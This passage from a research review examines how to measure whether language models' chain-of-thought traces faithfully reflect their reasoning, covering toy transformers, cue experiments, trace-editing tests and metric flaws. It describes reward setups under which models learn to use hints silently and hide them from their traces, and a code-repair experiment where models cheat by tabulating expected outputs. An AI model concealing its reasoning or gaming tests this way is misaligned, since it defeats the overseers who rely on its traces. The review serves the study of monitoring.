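The experimenter could then calculate a verbalization rate and subtract, for example, 0.1 from the reward for every C. A model that calculates correctly 70% of the time would earn 0.65 by using the cue openly, 0.70 by calculating honestly and 0.75 by using the cue silently. This is a conflicting reward in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense, and it creates the same incentive to conceal as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

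One could also reward the model for writing the correct product. The model could earn that reward and still follow the cue by writing 18 − 19 → 21. The product would be correct, but the answer would no longer depend on it. A reward meant to improve the trace could turn a model that works backwards into one that copies. The editing test would then detect a problem it had missed before.

### What only pretraining can supply

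In a model trained from scratch, the symbol C has no meaning beyond its use in the training data. If 30% of the demonstrators who use the cue write C, a well-trained model will write it about 30% of the time when it uses the cue. The experimenter therefore sets the initial verbalization rate, which researchers would have to measure in a language model. The toy model could show how rewards change that rate, or whether a model that learned to conceal one kind of cue also conceals another.

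A small transformer can't show why language models leave out cues when nobody has told them to, because it has none of the habits they may have picked up from human writing or preference tuning. It can learn what makes an explanation convincing only if the experimenter writes a rule for what counts as convincing. It also can't switch between several plausible arguments, as language models did when asked which of two places lies further south.

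Pretrained model organisms do have these habits, but researchers can't easily trace where they came from. A model that has also gone through instruction tuning may have been exposed to all four pressures before the experiment starts. The table therefore lists only the pressures that researchers added deliberately, and none of these setups combines all four.

| Setup | Pretrained on language | Explanations fitted to an answer | Cue | Outcome reward | Reward or penalty on wording |
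|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, noisy arithmetic | No | No | Only revealing multipliers | No | No |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, mazes | No | No | No | In later runs | No |
| Peng and colleagues, reverse-generated traces | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhong and colleagues, hidden rules | Yes | Yes, placed after the answer | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, post-hoc model | Yes | Requested in the prompt | Correct answer in the prompt | No | No |
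| Wang, Bau and Wallace, medical biases | Yes | No | Patient's sex, age or race | No, but training on answers alone | No |
| Singhal and Kumar, silent hint use | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Jia and colleagues, arithmetic with a professor's guess | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* | Yes | No | No | Yes, for behaviour | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, coin flips | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

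## Measuring faithfulness with and without ground truth

A generator's records contain the correct steps and the planted noise, but not the computation a trained model learned, so Wang and colleagues had to change a written step to find out whether their small transformers used it.

An intervention can only distinguish models that respond to it differently, as *SIFT* proves. Let *R*(*M*) be the record of how model *M* responds to every intervention in a fixed set, and suppose a detector computes its score from that record alone, as *g*(*R*(*M*)). If a faithful and an unfaithful model have the same record, they get the same score, whatever *g* is. This is why editing the step alone can't distinguish the forward and backward models in the arithmetic task with a cue.

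### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

Researchers who study language models usually lack even the generator's records, so they rely on proxy metrics. Several of these come from Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long.

In the early answering test, the researchers cut off the trace after each sentence and made the chat model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably didn't decide it. In another test, a different model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. For both tests, the researchers calculated an "area over the curve", which is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over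 positions in the trace. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

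The two tests ranked the eight tasks almost identically. But their scores don't measure how much a trace improves accuracy. Answers depended on the trace more for LogiQA than for any other task except AQuA, yet writing a trace raised LogiQA accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why traces helped. In a fourth test, they had a model reword the trace. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

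Each test has a limitation. Early answering shows when an answer becomes predictable, but not why. Once the trace has supplied the hard part of a calculation, a model may finish the rest silently, and the trace can still be a true account of what the model did. CIR, which Yu and colleagues used to study outcome rewards, has the same limitation.

The answer may stay the same after a mistake is inserted because the model corrects the mistake in the next sentence. In that case the model did use the trace. Some of the inserted mistakes may also be implausible, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% of them were plausible.

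Multiple-choice options add another problem. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is 7.2%, but the trace with the mistake gives 6%, which is not an option. The model chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have kept its original answer and appeared to ignore the trace.

Models don't normally write rows of dots, so a drop in accuracy, such as the slight one on two tasks, may come from the unfamiliar input. The dots didn't improve accuracy in one model from 2023, but that result may not apply to newer models, some of which Redwood Research found to benefit from irrelevant text. None of these tests checks whether a trace mentions the cue that decided the answer.

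### A score that follows accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that took less compute: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They took a high rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model appeared more faithful.

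They then repeated the comparison on synthetic problems that involved adding 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. The same-answer rate rose with model size and was higher on easier problems. The problem generator controls the difficulty and provides the correct sum, but the language model writes its own trace, and nobody knows how it added the numbers.

Accuracy alone can produce much of this pattern. If a model is right on a fraction *a* of questions with a trace and *b* without one, both answers are right, and therefore the same, on at least

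*a* + *b* − 1

of the questions. For ARC Easy, this is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1, or 92%, even if every answer given after a trace depended entirely on that trace. For AQuA, the sum is below zero, so accuracy sets no minimum. A model that can do an easy sum without writing will thus look unfaithful on it whatever role its trace plays.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter, such as A, which gives them a high same-answer rate for a trivial reason. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model chose the same letter as before the shuffle, and calculated

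corrected score = same-answer rate with and without a trace / same-letter rate after shuffling

The original rate had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (*R*² = 0.025), but the corrected score had a strong one (*R*² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may be too crude to provide much information about faithfulness.

Part of that correlation comes from the correction. With four options, a model that always picks A gets a corrected score of 1 (1/1), and so does one that guesses at random (0.25/0.25). A model that always finds the right answer, with or without a trace, gets 4 (1/0.25), because shuffling the options leaves the right answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time. The corrected score therefore rises with the ability to answer correctly without a trace. The stronger objection to the original measure is that accuracy sets a minimum for it.

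Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition test with Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model looked most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums. If difficulty determined which size looks most faithful, a smaller model should have done so on the two-digit sums, which are easier. But they tested only three sizes, so they could have missed a difference.

### Forgetting a step, or asking a reader

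Editing a trace tests whether a model uses the written text, while training the model to forget a step, as Zaman and Srivastava did, tests whether it relies on the same information internally. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tutek and colleagues in which such unlearning often changed answers at rates similar to those from inserting mistakes.

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model works out the hypotenuse of the 5-12-13 triangle silently and also writes it down. If someone changes the written 13 to 20, the model still gives the perimeter as 30. If training makes the model forget that the hypotenuse is 13, it may get the perimeter wrong. The answer doesn't depend on the written text, but the text describes something the model used. Unlearning can also give misleading results, because training that removes one fact may weaken related knowledge and change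 the answer for that reason.

Another approach is to have people read the traces. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four models on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Of the 1,183 traces in their breakdown, the experts judged 389 unfaithful, including 185 that led to a correct answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and the second most common was an explanation that selectively favoured the chosen answer.

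The experts' final labels agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the experts had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Even independent agreement would show only that two readers interpret a text the same way. A fitted step can look sound, and a model that skips a step in writing may have skipped it in its computation too. Shen and colleagues accept that these visible signs are substitutes for the model's unobservable reasoning, and leave checking whether the signs match that reasoning to future work.

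Language models can do this reading faster, but with the same limits. Earlier experiments with planted cues also showed that two automatic judges can give very different verdicts on the same traces.

### One trace, two verdicts

A model might be asked for the output of a function that doubles its input and adds 3. When the input is 4, the model writes "doubled value = 8" and answers 11. Self-consistency, one proxy for faithfulness, checks whether the answer follows from the trace. This trace passes because 8 + 3 = 11, and a human annotator would probably approve it too.

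Now the experimenter changes the 8 to 10, so the trace implies an answer of 13. If the model still answers 11, the same trace fails the editing test.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) ran both tests on short Python functions. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-235B gave an answer consistent with its own trace 74% of the time. It passed both tests only 16% of the time, so more than three quarters of the apparently faithful cases failed when the trace changed. A fixed rule determines the output that each edited trace implies, so the researchers have an exact prediction, as they would with a synthetic generator.

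The first test checks whether the text and answer agree, and the second checks what the model does when they don't. A model could fail the second test for two reasons. It may have computed the function itself and ignored the trace, as a skip-step transformer does. Or it may have read the trace, found that twice 4 isn't 10, and corrected the value.

Other results make error-spotting less likely as the main explanation. Across the benchmarks, models usually followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections were made only where the model's own trace was wrong, and those problems were probably harder.

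Whether a model can reach the answer without the trace seems to matter more. In a task of adding up points from a grading rubric, Llama 3.1 70B passed the consistency test 70% of the time and both tests 64% of the time. The model needed the rubric entries to calculate the total, whereas a model that can run a short function has little need for a written trace. When Somov and colleagues let models pass the written structure to a tool that calculated the result, most of the gap disappeared. Some failures may therefore come from difficulty applying the rule rather than from ignoring the trace.

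A measure can even suggest that the right trace gets in the way. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated

100 × (original margin − new margin) / |original margin|

On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B was 99.0% accurate and scored −52.5, meaning its margin grew by about half. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model doesn't rely on its trace. But the test also deletes the steps after the error, so the margin may have grown because of the deletion rather than the error.

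On a task of tracking nested brackets, a probe of the same model's activations recovered the correct depth 82.0% of the time, but the model answered none of the problems correctly. Finding a correct intermediate result inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it. Each task had only 100 traces.

### Checking the metrics

Jia and colleagues compared several metrics on cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Four language models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One of the metrics, KL-Nec, is the difference between the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace:

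KL-Nec = D(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A higher value should mean the answer depends more on the trace. But KL-Nec was higher for the DeepSeek model, and the difference was statistically significant. Gradient-based metrics, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, put the models in the expected order.

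Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec alone does not reliably show which model is more faithful. However, the judges assessed whether the traces were complete, while KL-Nec measures how much the answer causally depends on the trace. Even if a trace openly credits the hint, a model without access to that trace can still copy the hinted answer from the prompt. KL-Nec may therefore have measured dependence correctly and still ranked the models in the "wrong" order. Comparing two models is also a weak test, because a useless metric has an even chance of ranking them correctly.

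Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment is stronger evidence for the gradient metrics. Models could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with four modified versions. Three of these made the models much more likely to reveal the cheating in their traces and also reduced the answer's measured sensitivity to the prompt.

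A metric based on probabilities can also exaggerate tiny changes. Liu and colleagues measured necessity, using the answer's probability with the trace (*p*) and without it (*q*):

necessity = (ln *p* − ln *q*) / −(ln *p* + ln *q*)

Necessity is 0.82 if removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 99.9% to 99%, but only 0.40 if the probability falls from 60% to 30%. The first change would rarely affect the answer, yet its score is about twice as high. Jia and colleagues found a related problem with a metric computed by blocking the answer's access to the prompt. When a model's confidence in its answers was very high, the result depended strongly on the exact level of confidence.

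Liu and colleagues calculated similar scores for rewording and replacing the traces of their model organisms. The scores mostly changed as expected, but at different points in training, and the signal for coded traces tended to fade later.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier because the post-hoc model could still copy the answer from its prompt. The researchers also compared each flawed model with a healthy version of itself. Someone testing a deployed model usually has no such version, so they have no obvious way to decide what score counts as too low.

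The expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench can be used to compare methods for detecting unfaithfulness in ordinary traces. Shen and colleagues report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a method's flagged traces that experts had labelled unfaithful with the share of all unfaithful traces that the method flagged. The last row gives the average over all 16 combinations of model and question set.

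| Model and questions | Random guessing | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Language model judging the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 37.4 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, algebra | 40.7 | 28.6 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biology | 37.5 | 35.7 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, biology | 20.3 | 63.2 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| All combinations | 32.2 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 62.3 |

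The judge usually agreed most closely with the experts, except on Gemini's biology traces. This is partly expected because both read the text and look for suspicious signs. An intervention may correctly show that a smooth, plausible trace had no effect on the answer, but score lower if the experts labelled that trace faithful. The scores measure agreement with expert readers, which may differ from accuracy about the model.

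Detectors that perform well on familiar data may also perform worse on unfamiliar data. *SIFT* tested six detectors on 14,996 traces derived from 750 questions. A detector based on responses to edited traces had an AUC of 0.85 on familiar data, but 0.61 on a new subject, 0.64 on a new model and 0.57 in another language. The paper's own detector, which reads the model's internal states, scored 0.75 on familiar data and between 0.65 and 0.71 on unfamiliar data. It achieved its best results on another measure, the stability of its verdicts, partly by giving no verdict on about half of the traces.

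The paper attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to random differences between training runs, but its own table shows this for only one detector. For the other five, those differences account for 27% to 30%, so changes in the data still matter a great deal. The low agreement the paper reports between detectors, a kappa of 0.38, comes from only two of them. Lanham and colleagues' two tests agreed much better, but on the ranking of whole tasks. Metrics can agree that algebra traces matter more than science traces and still disagree about which individual traces are unfaithful.

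### From synthetic traces to language models

A synthetic task can show that a metric is broken. If a metric indicates that a skip-step transformer relies on its written step, nobody should trust it on a larger model. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that the metric works on language models, partly because the same edit can affect the two kinds of model differently. The arithmetic transformers are trained on wrong steps throughout and must answer immediately after the edited one, so an unchanged answer is clear evidence that they did not rely on that step. The same result is ambiguous in a language model, which may treat an inserted error as unusual, comment on it and recover.

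So a metric validated only on synthetic traces shouldn't be used to judge whether individual traces from a language model are faithful. The idea of the intervention still applies, but researchers have to establish its error rate and the threshold for calling a trace unfaithful again for language models.

Researchers could do this by constructing known cases from a language model itself. They could give a fresh copy of the model the trace without the question, so that its answer must depend on the trace. They could also have a fresh copy answer from the question alone and then attach a separately written trace, so that the answer cannot depend on the trace. A sound measure of causal dependence should separate the two groups even when their answers are equally accurate and their traces equally long, whereas a metric that merely follows accuracy would not.

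Completeness needs a separate test with randomly assigned cues. Researchers would have to confirm that a cue changed the answer, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions about whether the trace mentions the cue. For either property, they should then set the threshold and apply it unchanged to new models, subjects and languages, including models whose flaws arose in ordinary training.

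Some individual results are useful even before such validation. If a targeted edit to one step repeatedly changes the answer to exactly what the edited step implies, the model can almost certainly use that step. If the answer stays the same, the experimenter still has to find out whether the model ignored the edit or corrected it.
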